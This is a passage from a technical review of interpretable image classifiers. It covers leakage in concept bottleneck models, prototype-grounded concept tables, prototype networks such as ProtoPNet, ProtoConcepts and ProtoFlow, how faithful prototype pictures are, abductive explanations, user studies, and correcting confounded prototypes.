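Here y is the answer, c the hard concepts, ĉ the soft scores, and H the entropy, which measures uncertainty. Of the eight digits other than 3 and 4, four are odd and four are even. If all eight are equally common, the hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about whether such a digit is odd or even. If the soft scores let the second stage predict the answer with 90% certainty, 0.47 bits remain and 0.53 bits have leaked. In a real network, researchers can only estimate these quantities. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested one estimate mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to compute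 it.

Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards any score that helps predict the answer. However, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that soft scores carried extra information even when the first stage had finished training before the task was introduced, and even when the concepts were unrelated to the task.

Leakage makes a bottleneck less useful for explaining answers and for correcting them. A person who reads "is a 3: 0.07" would not guess that this score is the reason for the answer "even". If someone correctly sets the score to 0, the leaked information is lost and the answer may get worse.

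*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches the second stage some other way. The paper proposes training the model to answer correctly even when a person has set all its concepts, so that corrections keep working. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user then cannot fully reconstruct the model's reasoning, but replies that an incomplete list prevents this anyway. Leakage is a more serious problem for someone who wants to edit the model, because leaked information has no name and no stored entry to change.

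### A table of pictures and concepts

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of misnamed concepts by putting prototypes between the image and the concepts. Its Prototype-Grounded Concept Model (PGCM) still learns from images with concept labels, but it can predict a concept only by matching part of the image with a prototype. Each prototype has a picture.

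First, a segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair, skin, lips and nose of a face. The prototype selector encodes each part and compares it with every prototype, usually with a dot product. A softmax turns the results into shares. Another network, the image decoder, turns each prototype into a picture, and a third, the concept decoder, gives the probability that each named concept applies to it. Their outputs form the concept alignment table, which has one row per prototype.

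Suppose the part is a red rubber cylinder and the table has three rows, with probabilities rounded to 0 or 1:

| Prototype's picture | Share | Red | Cube | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red metal cube | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red rubber cylinder | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue rubber cylinder | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network averages each column using the shares as weights, which gives 0.9 for red, 0.6 for cube and 0.6 for metal. It turns values above 0.5 into "yes", so all three become "yes", which is right for the colour but wrong for the shape and material. The last stage receives only these hard concepts, which prevents the kind of leakage that soft scores allow.

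Each column of the table also defines a concept. An object counts as red if it looks enough like one of the prototypes marked red. If a prototype marked "has stripes" had a picture showing only grass, a person could see the mistake without testing the network on new images.

### What the training terms do

Training minimises four terms, which follow from a standard lower bound on the probability of the image parts, concept labels and answer:

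loss = −log p(y | c) + Σᵢ [ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ (−log p(cᵢ | j) − log p(xᵢ | j)) + KL(qᵢ ‖ uniform) ]

Here xᵢ is the i-th part of the image, cᵢ its concept labels, and qᵢⱼ the share that the selector gives to prototype j.

The first term is the cross-entropy of the answer given the concepts. The second, −log p(cᵢ | j), penalises a prototype, in proportion to its share, for predicting the wrong concepts. If the red metal cube gives "not a cube" a probability of 0.01, it adds 0.6 × 4.6, or about 2.8, to the loss for the cylinder. Training can reduce this loss by moving the share to another prototype or by changing this prototype's concepts.

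The third term is the reconstruction loss. Apart from constants, it is the squared pixel difference between the part and the prototype's picture, again weighted by the share. It draws the pictures towards real image parts and makes the selector favour prototypes that look like the part. Together, the second and third terms require a prototype to match in both meaning and appearance, which ProtoPNet's training does not.

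The last term measures how far the shares are from an even split. With 30 prototypes, it is zero if each receives a 1/30 share and reaches log 30, or about 3.4, if one receives everything. This term keeps the selector from settling on a few prototypes before the others can become useful. Colamonaco and colleagues also weight the reconstruction and selection terms to balance them against the other terms.

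### Keeping hidden information out of a prototype

These terms alone would not make the pictures trustworthy. A prototype is a list of numbers, and one of them could affect the concept decoder without affecting the image decoder. The table might then show a dull red sphere labelled "metal", with nothing in the picture to explain the label. To prevent this, the network turns each prototype e into its picture and then encodes the picture again:

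e′ = encoder(image decoder(e))

It uses only e′ to select prototypes and predict concepts, so two prototypes with identical pictures must have identical concepts. This rules out information that is absent from the picture, but a generated picture could still contain faint patterns that no person would notice. Halfway through training, the network therefore replaces each picture with the most similar image part from the training data and keeps it fixed. Like ProtoPNet's patches, these image parts can still be ambiguous.

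Segmentation is a further safeguard because the network blacks out everything outside a part before encoding it, so the grass around a well-segmented zebra cannot influence "has stripes". The bird experiments lack this safeguard because Colamonaco and colleagues treated each whole photograph as a single part. They also trained on encodings from another network, so the decoder reconstructs encodings rather than images. These prototypes can therefore be shown only as whole training photographs, including the background.

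The table below compares the PGCM with a standard concept bottleneck model. Results are percentages averaged over three training runs. Concept accuracy gives equal weight to images with and without each concept. The tasks are adding two coloured digits, predicting whether a celebrity's face is labelled "young", "attractive" and "male", and naming a bird's species.

| Images | Concepts, standard | Concepts, PGCM | Task, standard | Task, PGCM |
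|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 81.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Birds | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |

The PGCM loses accuracy only on the faces, where 120 prototypes have to cover every kind of hair, skin, lips and nose. More prototypes gave higher accuracy in tests on the CLEVR-Hans scenes, but they also give a person more rows to check, and the bird model already has 350.

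### Editing the table and correcting one image

A person can revise a PGCM by relabelling, removing or adding a prototype. In conference slides, Colamonaco and colleagues give the example of a blue cylinder labelled red in the table. Changing its label to blue affects every later image that matches this prototype. If the person removes the row instead, such images will match the remaining prototypes. To add a prototype, a person supplies a picture, and the encoder and concept decoder compute the rest of the row.

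To test these revisions, Colamonaco and colleagues trained the network on coloured digits with some wrong labels. Each 3 had a 30% chance of being labelled 1, and each 4 a 30% chance of being labelled 8. If all digits are equally common, this affects about 6% of them. Some prototypes then paired a picture with the wrong concept. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. The network reaches 99.2% with clean labels, so relabelling recovered about 5.0 of the 6.4 percentage points lost, without retraining. Relabelling may do better than removal because the network keeps a picture for that style of digit, but the results vary too much over three runs to be sure.

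An intervention does not change the table. In the example of the red rubber cylinder, a person could tell the network that the part matches the second prototype, or only that it is not a cube. In an ordinary bottleneck, saying that it is not a cube would correct the shape but leave "metal" wrong. The PGCM can instead ignore every prototype marked as a cube, which excludes the first row. If the other two shares are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25, the averages become 0.75 for red and 0 for both cube and metal, which corrects both the shape and the material.

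The same mechanism can introduce a mistake. If the object had been a red metal cylinder, removing the first row would have changed "metal" from right to wrong. The benefit therefore depends on how reliably the concepts occur together. In simulations that corrected concepts in random order, the linked corrections worked better than separate ones on the digits and especially on the birds, whose attributes are strongly correlated, but worse on the faces.

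Colamonaco and colleagues also ask whether people can verify the concepts by looking at the table. Their evidence is a selection of rows whose concepts they consider clearly recognisable. They report no test in which other people searched a table for mistakes. The noisy digits are easy to check, since anyone can see that a picture of a 3 should not have the label 1. Judging whether a cropped nose deserves the label "pointy" is much harder, and a user may not stay attentive through 120 rows of faces.

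### Comparing chest X-rays with known findings

Doctors did take part in tests of a related design for medical images. Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, base their network, CSR, on the way radiologists consult an atlas of typical cases. CSR has a set of prototypes for each medical finding, such as fluid in the lung or an enlarged heart. Each prototype belongs to exactly one finding, whereas a PGCM prototype can carry several concepts.

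The network first learns to predict which findings are present in an X-ray, and in doing so produces a map for each finding that shows where the evidence for it is. Averaging a training image's patch encodings, weighted by this map, gives one encoding of the finding in that image. Further training moves these encodings towards prototypes of the same finding and away from prototypes of other findings. Finally, the network replaces each prototype with the nearest of these encodings, much as ProtoPNet does, so a doctor can look at the training image it came from.

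For a new X-ray, the network computes the cosine similarity between every patch and every prototype and keeps each prototype's highest value. The last layer predicts the disease from these values. The design needs no segmentation and maps where each finding appears, but it lacks the PGCM's protection against leakage. With 14 findings and 100 prototypes for each, the last layer receives 1,400 continuous values.

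If a doctor sees that a finding is absent, she can reject it, and the network sets the scores of all that finding's prototypes to zero for that image. She can also draw boxes on the X-ray to mark areas as important or to be ignored. The network multiplies similarities by 1 in important areas, by 0 in ignored areas, and by 0.2 elsewhere. A similarity of 0.5 in an important area then outweighs one of 0.8 outside the boxes, which falls to 0.16.

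Huy and colleagues compared the models by macro F1, a score out of 100 that combines false alarms and missed cases and gives every class equal weight. On a tuberculosis collection, CSR scored 94.4, the best ProtoPNet 94.1, a joint concept bottleneck 88.6 and an independent one only 24.5. CSR's lead over the best alternative was larger on a second collection of chest X-rays (54.6 to 50.1) and on skin images (71.5 to 69.9). The gap between the two bottlenecks on the tuberculosis images may be partly due to leakage in the joint one, but the independent one is also trained on true labels and then given predicted scores.

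Participants reviewed only cases where the network's two most likely diagnoses were less than 30 percentage points apart. A medical student raised the score from 94.4 to 95.1 by rejecting findings, to 94.7 by drawing boxes, and to 94.9 by doing both. A person without medical training, who could only draw boxes, raised it to 94.5. This is weak evidence that the corrections help, because there was only one participant of each kind and every gain was below one point.

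Revising the prototypes had a much larger effect. A doctor looked through the atlas of prototypes and discarded 14 of the 1,400 because they showed something other than the finding. The point of strongest evidence for tuberculosis then lay inside the dataset's box around the diseased area in 79.5% of cases, up from 60.9%, while the F1 score fell from 94.4 to 94.0. Huy and colleagues suggest that the discarded prototypes had contributed to accuracy through shortcuts. The result shows that a specialist can find harmful prototypes by looking at them, which the PGCM experiments did not test. It does not show how many the doctor missed, or whether another doctor would discard the same ones.

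An independent attempt to reproduce CSR did much worse. Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *GRAPE*, rebuilt it for the same tuberculosis collection, but split the images differently and used three concepts instead of 14. Their version scored 70.6, compared with 97.8 for a concept bottleneck trained end to end, and its strongest evidence lay inside the marked area in only 7.7% of cases. The different set-ups rule out a direct comparison with the original results, but CSR's advantage evidently does not carry over to every choice of concepts and training data.

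Khanbayov and colleagues also point out that CSR applies a doctor's box even when the network associates that area with the wrong finding, which strengthens the error. Huy and colleagues had noticed this and advised doctors to reject the wrong finding as well. *GRAPE* adds an automatic check. The doctor states which finding the box is meant to show and gets a warning if another finding's average match to the area is more than 0.05 higher. In simulations, the check caught 85% of wrong annotations at a favourable setting, but far fewer when set to keep false alarms at a level realistic for a clinic.

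## Whether a prototype image shows what the network uses

A doctor who discards a prototype because its picture shows the wrong thing assumes that the picture is a reliable guide to what the network does. In networks like ProtoPNet, this rests on four premises:

1. The picture is a fair picture of the stored point.
2. Patches that are close together in latent space look alike to a person.
3. The region highlighted in the new image is what caused the activation.
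4. The prototypes in the explanation are enough to account for the answer.

ProtoPNet computes its answer as a weighted sum of the activations, so the activations determine the answer. The four premises are about the step from pictures to activations, and any one of them can be false even if the other three are true.

### What a single picture leaves open

Projection makes a ProtoPNet prototype identical to the encoding of one training patch, so the patch accurately depicts the prototype. But an encoder that measured only how blue a patch is would give the same encoding to equally blue patches of a blue jay's wing, a flower and the sky. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024), in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, argue that a single encoded point can never show whether a blue jay prototype represents colour, shape or feather texture.

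One remedy is to score how important each of these visual properties is for each prototype. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) credit Nauta and others with this method but object that a high score for texture does not show which texture the prototype represents.

Their own design, ProtoConcepts, gives each prototype several pictures. A prototype is a ball in latent space, and every training patch whose encoding lies inside the ball serves as a picture of it. If the pictures show different body parts in the same shade of blue, the prototype probably represents that shade. ProtoConcepts also changes ProtoPNet's activation formula:

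activation = the smaller of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) and log((r + 1) / (r + ε))

Here d is the distance from a patch to the centre of the ball, and r sets the ball's size. The second term caps the activation, so all patches inside the ball get the same score. With r = 1 and ε = 0.0001, patches at squared distances of 0.2 and 0.8 both score 0.69, whereas in ProtoPNet they would score 1.79 and 0.81. A patch at a squared distance of 4 lies outside the ball and scores 0.22 in both networks. Pictures in a ball can therefore be swapped without changing the activation, which is not true in designs that simply display a prototype's nearest patches.

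Training has to fill the balls without making them too large. ProtoPNet's clustering loss uses only the closest prototype of the correct class, while ProtoConcepts uses several, which draws patches towards more balls. Another term penalises large radii. After training, ProtoConcepts removes any ball that contains no training patch, because it has no picture to show.

Ma and colleagues tested different starting radii for the balls in a version of ProtoPool with 202 prototypes. With a radius of 4.0, only 61 prototypes had pictures, and accuracy on the bird photographs was 81.5%. With 4.5, 188 had pictures and accuracy was 85.2%, and with 5.0, all 202 had pictures and accuracy was 85.0%. A drop in accuracy can be a sign that the balls are too small, but accuracy was nearly the same for the two larger sizes, so a person would have to judge whether the pictures in a larger ball still have something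 in common.

The extra pictures can change a person's interpretation of a prototype. ProtoPNet identified a male ruby-throated hummingbird using a prototype whose single picture showed a red throat. The corresponding ball in ProtoConcepts contained both red and grey throats, between a grey head and a white breast, which suggests that the red was not essential. However, the two networks were trained separately, so the comparison does not prove that the picture of the red throat was misleading about ProtoPNet's prototype.

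Carmichael and colleagues' ProtoFlow can turn any point in its latent space back into an image exactly. Its encoder is a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions, so two different images cannot share an encoding. Each class has several prototypes, and each prototype is a Gaussian distribution. The probability of a class is its share of the total density at the image's encoding.

A picture of a prototype's mean leaves out the distribution's spread, which also affects the network's answer. Suppose latent space has one dimension and two equally weighted prototypes, A with mean 0 and B with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. An image encoded at 1 has a density of 0.242 under A and 0.054 under B, so A gets 82% of the probability. If B's standard deviation were 3, the image's density under B would be 0.106 and A would get only 69%. ProtoFlow can show the spread by drawing random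 points from the distribution and running the encoder backwards to turn them into images.

A picture of a single point in a prototype, such as its mean, can look very different from random samples from the same prototype. Carmichael and colleagues found this when they trained two versions of their model on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. One version had an extra loss that encouraged it to give two altered copies of an image the same class. Its prototypes' means made good pictures, but the random samples were noise. In the version without this loss, the means were blurry and uninformative, while the samples resembled real images of the right class.

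The second version encoded the training images much closer to the means, which helps explain why its samples looked real. An exact inverse guarantees that the network maps a generated picture back to the point it came from, but that point may lie far from where the network encodes real images. Even the mean is an unusual point in a space with many dimensions. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and a typical sample from a Gaussian with that many coordinates lies about √3,072, or 55, standard deviations from the mean.

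ProtoFlow reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with a published result of 84.9% for ProtoPNet. On harder datasets of flowers and pets, it reached only 59.8% and 53.6%. The pretrained flows it builds on accept images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, which may be too small to show the details that distinguish similar species.

A sharp picture is also weak evidence that the prototype itself has learned something. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments on handwritten digits using networks with a decoder, like Li and colleagues' network. In one test, the prototypes stayed fixed at random positions while the rest of the network was trained. The network's accuracy was comparable to that of one with learned prototypes, and its decoder still produced sharp digits. Training can move the encodings of real digits towards any fixed point and adjust the decoder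 to produce digits there.

### Latent distance and visible likeness

The network compares encodings, not pictures, so a person can follow the comparison only if patches with similar encodings also look similar. Chen and colleagues found that they generally do in ProtoPNet. The patches nearest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, those nearest to another were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, and those nearest to a third were gulls' feet.

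This evidence comes from ordinary photographs, where several features occur together. The nearest patches came mostly from the prototype's own species, so they shared a head shape, a colour and perhaps a typical background. An encoder that responded to any one of these features could have found the same patches.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) looked for cases where similarity in the network's latent space does not match visible similarity. They tested ProtoPNet with noise crafted to mislead it and, separately, with the traces left by JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. Both could make the network's explanations misleading and its decisions incoherent.

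Crafted noise can work because many tiny changes add up. Suppose one coordinate of an encoding is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a 32 × 32 patch, with every weight either 0.1 or −0.1. Real encoders are more complicated, but the arithmetic is similar. A person can't see a change of 0.004 in each value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about one brightness level out of 256. If every change raises the sum, the coordinate increases by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.004, or about 1.23. A patch that was 1.23 away from a prototype could then match it exactly, which would raise the prototype's activation from 0.51 to the maximum of 9.21.

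Random noise has much less effect, since most of the changes cancel out. In the same example, changes of random sign would typically move the coordinate by only about 0.02. Carmichael and colleagues tested ProtoFlow by adding random noise to images from three datasets, and found that between 88% and 99.5% of images kept the same most likely prototype. This shows that the matches are stable under random noise. It does not show that they are stable under noise calculated to change them, so it does not answer Hoffmann and colleagues' objection.

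Calculated noise matters mainly if someone wants to deceive the people who check a model, but compression can mislead them by accident. If the photographs of one species came from a website that compresses its images heavily, the compression artifacts would be a confounder. The network could match these artifacts while the prototype's picture showed a wing.

Some mismatches occur without a hidden signal. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on the bird photographs and on a set of 30 everyday classes. One prototype for the rusty blackbird showed a neck, but its best matches in test images included the neck, eyes and beak. A prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles.

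Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head. Two of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes then belonged to other species. When they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees instead, one of the closest prototypes was a piece of background from another class. ProtoTree followed the same path through its tree despite these changes. Retraining ProtoPNet with the altered training images that ProtoTree uses did not make it more stable. They suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes are farther apart because there are fewer of them, so a small shift in an encoding is less likely to change the closest match.

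Even when the images are simple, a prototype image may not show what the network uses. On rendered scenes made of a few shapes, a ProtoTree prototype that showed the edges of a cube matched a sphere. All of ProtoPNet's prototypes for one class showed the background, yet the network's accuracy was high.

### What lies outside the highlighted region

When ProtoPNet marks the head of a sparrow, the activation may also depend on other parts of the image, although a person would naturally assume that the head caused it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) call this spatial explanation misalignment in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They explain that the network computes its similarity map near the end of the encoder, where each patch encoding may depend on pixels far outside the highlighted region.

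A patch's encoding can depend on much more of the photograph than the patch nominally covers. In a typical convolutional encoder, each number depends on a 3 × 3 neighbourhood in the previous layer, so every layer extends the area it covers by one step on each side. Each time the encoder halves the resolution, one step spans twice as many pixels of the photograph. VGG-19, one of the encoders that researchers use with ProtoPNet, has 16 such layers and halves the resolution five times, so one patch encoding can depend on an area of 268 × 268 pixels. The photograph measures only 224 × 224, so the encoding of the central patch can depend on all of it, although the patch nominally covers 32 × 32 pixels, or 2% of the photograph.

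Pixels near the centre of this area usually have more influence than distant ones, so the highlighted region may still contain most of what affects the activation. Changing the pixels outside the region and checking whether the activation changes tests this directly. If the bird's head alone caused the activation, replacing the branch behind the bird should not change it. Sacha and colleagues developed a benchmark with several measures of misalignment. They also developed a method to compensate for misalignment, and report that it is effective on existing networks.

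Enlarging ProtoPNet's coarse activation map is another source of error. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) instead traces the activation back through the network's layers to the pixels that contributed to it. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues compared the two methods on several birds. For the western grebe, ProtoPNet's region loosely covered the body or tail, while PRP highlighted the edges of the upper body. For the red-breasted merganser, the prototype image showed the back of the head, but PRP highlighted the beak.

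A more precise map does not always make the prototype easier to understand. PRP often highlighted whichever prominent edges were closest, and seeing its maps did not always make Sinhamahapatra and colleagues more certain about which part mattered. When two maps disagree, as they do for the merganser, a person needs another test to decide between them.

ProtoFlow has the same difficulty despite its exact inverse, because each of its encodings describes the whole image. To find the important parts, Carmichael and colleagues start with the average of all training images, replace one rectangle with the corresponding rectangle from the new image, and calculate how likely the result is under a prototype. They repeat this across the image to make a heat map. They call the method approximate and say that attributing a prototype to particular pixels is, strictly speaking, inappropriate.

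To check the map, they started with an image of random pixels and restored the real ones, beginning with those the map ranked highest. The likelihood rose substantially faster than when they restored pixels in random order, so the map contains information. But the random image also had a high likelihood, which fell as soon as they restored some pixels at random. An image can evidently score high under a prototype without visibly resembling it.

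The surest remedy is to prevent pixels outside a region from reaching that region's encoding. According to Carmichael and colleagues, a few part-prototype networks do this by limiting how much of the image can affect each encoding or by processing pieces of the image separately. The Prototype-Grounded Concept Model does it through segmentation. However, such a network cannot use a part's surroundings, even when they would help to identify the part.

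### How many activations fix the answer

Even with a fair picture and an accurate heat map, a person may not know what a prototype contributes to the answer. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* describes a network with four prototypes that distinguished zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. One prototype was clearly a 0, and the 12 test images closest to it were all zeros, which the network classified correctly. Yet when the experimenters converted that prototype's weights into shares, 66% went to "others", the opposite of what a person who saw only the picture would have assumed. The other prototypes must have outweighed it on those 12 images.

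Showing the weights solves this particular problem, but an explanation with only the strongest prototypes may still omit some that matter. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, ask which activations someone must know before the answer follows with certainty. Their example is a network that distinguishes two kinds of penguin:

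| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor scores 47 and the royal 115, so the network classifies the image as a royal penguin. An explanation with one prototype would show only the royal's beak, with an activation of 8, which implies that no other activation exceeds 8. Another image with activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 would fit the same explanation, but the emperor would score 137 and the royal 115, so the network would classify it as an emperor penguin.

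Adding the next strongest activation, 3 for the emperor's neck patch, makes the explanation sufficient, because the three unreported activations can then each be at most 3. The worst case for the royal is 3 for the emperor's beak, 3 for the back and belly, and 0 for the royal's crests. Even then, the emperor scores 81 and the royal 95, so the answer cannot change.

Soria and colleagues' algorithm applies this test to every rival class. It sets each unreported activation to whichever extreme favours the rival most, and adds the next strongest prototype to the explanation until the predicted class wins against all rivals. They call the result an abductive latent explanation. They trained ProtoPNets on seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class, and counted how many activations the explanations needed on average:

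| Images | Prototypes at the start | Activations needed, all answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | None sampled |
| Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

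Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of these networks' original explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading. The averages do not quite establish this, because a few very long explanations can raise an average. The average for correctly identified cars is only 12.3 activations, so many of those explanations may need fewer than ten.

Their standard is also very strict, because an explanation must hold for every combination of activations within the limits, including some that no image could produce, such as strong matches to the heads of fifty species in a photograph of one bird. An explanation that fails the test may therefore still be sufficient for every real photograph. But the explanation itself doesn't show whether it is, and the average of 217 activations for correctly identified birds is far more than ten.

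The geometry of latent space can narrow the limits on a prototype's activation. If a patch lies at a distance of 1 from one prototype, and that prototype lies at a distance of 5 from another, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the second. Its activation for the second prototype can then be at most 0.06. These explanations list pairs of patches and prototypes. On CIFAR-10, where the encoder produces only one patch per image, explanations of correct answers needed 6.6 pairs on average, compared with 36.9 activations without the geometry. On the birds, explanations needed 671 pairs for correct answers and all 98,000 pairs for wrong ones.

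*Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to networks with other measures of similarity. TesNet compares the directions of encodings, while the Gaussian network gives each prototype its own spread. The table shows the average number of activations each network needed when the algorithm added them in order of strength. The number for TesNet on pets is calculated from the published percentage, 4.4% of its prototypes.

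| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |
| TesNet | 295 | About 16 | 58 |
| Gaussian network | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| ProtoPool | Not trained successfully | Not trained successfully | 67 |

ProtoPNet's figures differ from those of 2025 by up to a third, so they depend on the trained model as well as the design. The figures are also averages, and individual images vary widely. On the birds, PIP-Net's average is 18 with a standard deviation of 38, so its explanations must be short for many birds and very long for a few.

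A different shortcut works for PIP-Net because its weights are mostly zero and never negative. An explanation can start with all the prototypes that have a nonzero weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly. Every other activation is at most 1, so there is a limit to how much the unlisted prototypes can add to a rival class's score. Suppose the predicted class scores 5, and a rival scores 1 from the listed prototypes and has weights of 2 and 1.5 on unlisted ones. The rival can reach at most 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5, so it cannot win. The shortcut reduced PIP-Net's explanations to 103 activations on the flowers and 30 on the pets, but lengthened them on the birds.

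ProtoTree avoids the problem in another way. When an image follows a single path through the tree, the eight or so comparisons along that path determine the prediction.

### What people can do with the explanations

A person may find an explanation convincing but be unable to predict the network's answer, or may predict the answer but not notice that it is wrong. User studies test these abilities separately, if at all. Soria and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davoodi and others as showing that people can interpret prototypes. But Ma and colleagues cite HIVE, an evaluation of visual explanations by Kim, Meister and others (2022), as evidence of a gap between prototype networks' explanations and what people consider visually similar.

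Ma and colleagues modelled their test of ProtoConcepts on HIVE. For each of ten randomly chosen test photographs of birds, they took the two species to which the network gave the highest probabilities. Participants saw the most strongly activated prototypes for both species, without the probabilities, and had to say which species the network had predicted. One survey used explanations from ProtoPNet and the other from ProtoConcepts. The researchers collected 50 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, and excluded one from each survey because its written answers made no sense.

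With ProtoPNet's explanations, participants chose correctly 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. With ProtoConcepts, they chose correctly 62.1% of the time, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.003). Showing several pictures per prototype therefore helped people predict the network's choice, but they were still wrong almost 40% of the time. The choice was hard because the two species were always the network's leading candidates. Participants also saw only the strongest prototypes, which may not be enough to determine the answer, as the penguin example shows. The test used ten photographs, which is too few to show how well the result would hold for other birds.

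In an easier task, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed 15 people prototypes from networks trained on everyday photographs and asked them to guess which of ten classes each prototype belonged to. They were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. ProtoPNet's prototypes often show a large part of the object, and a picture of a whole snowmobile makes the class obvious. ProtoTree shares its prototypes among many classes, so those near the top of the tree may show something unrelated to the class in question.

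When the same participants learned the class and judged each prototype individually, only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's received full marks for usefulness. Evidently, people can recognise a class from ten pictures without every picture being informative. The task also tests whether people recognise what the pictures show, which is weak evidence of whether they could predict the network's answer for a new photograph.

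Neither study asked participants to tell the network's correct answers from its mistakes, which a doctor checking a diagnosis has to do. The trial of CSR came closer, since its one medical student had to notice wrong findings to reject them. The length of an abductive latent explanation might warn of a mistake, because wrong answers needed longer explanations on average. For the cars, wrong answers needed 141 activations and correct ones 12, while for the birds the figures were 352 and 217. Soria and colleagues propose using length to measure the network's uncertainty, but they did not test whether it helps people catch errors.

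## Correcting part-prototype networks after training

A person who has identified a bad prototype still has to change the network. In the Neural Concept Binder or a concept alignment table, editing one stored entry can be enough. ProtoPNet is harder to correct because it learns its encoder, prototypes and class weights from the same photographs, and a confounder in those photographs can affect all three.

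*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bird classifier. Every training photograph of the crested auklet, a seabird, has a blue square on it, and one of the species' prototypes comes to match the square. The network then fails to recognise auklets without a square and mistakes other birds with a square for auklets. To fix this, a person has to stop the network from using that prototype, prevent it from learning the square again through another one, and preserve its ability to tell the birds apart.

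### What deletion leaves behind

The most direct correction is to delete the prototype. Suppose the auklet has two prototypes, one for the square and one for the head, and the albatross also has two. The table shows invented scores for two test photographs, calculated with ProtoPNet's activation formula and class weights of 1 for a species' own prototypes and 0 for all others.

| Test photograph | Auklet score before deletion | Auklet score after deletion | Albatross score |
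|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross with a blue square | 4.61 + 0.22 = 4.83 | 0.22 | 2.48 |
| Auklet without a square | 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.10 |

Deleting the prototype corrects the answer for the albatross but not for the auklet, because the remaining prototype matches the auklet's head poorly. The square was enough to identify every auklet in the training photographs, so a better head prototype would barely have reduced the training loss.

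Further training could improve the head prototype, but Bontempelli and colleagues call this solution very fragile. The squares are still in the training photographs, and a remaining prototype could move to them. Freezing the remaining prototypes and retraining only the class weights prevents this, but the network then has to rely on prototypes that were of little use before, and its accuracy is typically poor.

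Deleting a prototype works better if the network has other good prototypes to use. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) reports that people can correct a network for detecting fractures and skin cancer by disabling unwanted prototypes, such as one that matches text on an X-ray. PIP-Net trains its encoder before it learns the classes, so a confounder may be less likely to crowd out other prototypes. Its class weights are also never negative, so disabling a prototype can only lower the scores of the classes that use it.

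### Marking the relevant pixels

A developer can penalise a prototype, rather than delete it, for responding to the wrong part of an image. *IAIA-BL* (2021) does this in a version of ProtoPNet that classifies the edges of breast masses on mammograms. Doctors mark the relevant area of a training image, and an extra loss penalises activations outside it.

In Bontempelli and colleagues' version of this loss, the network enlarges a prototype's activation map to the size of the image and sets it to zero inside the marked area. The penalty is the square root of the sum of the squares of the remaining values. For example, if the map's values are 3 inside the area and 1, 2 and 2 outside it, the penalty is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. Prototypes of other classes incur a penalty wherever they activate, including inside the marked area.

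IAIA-BL combines two kinds of annotation because detailed annotation takes time. According to *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), a training batch contains 75 images with only the lesion marked and 10 on which a radiologist has marked the parts that matter for judging the lesion's edge. The loss uses whichever annotation is available for each image.

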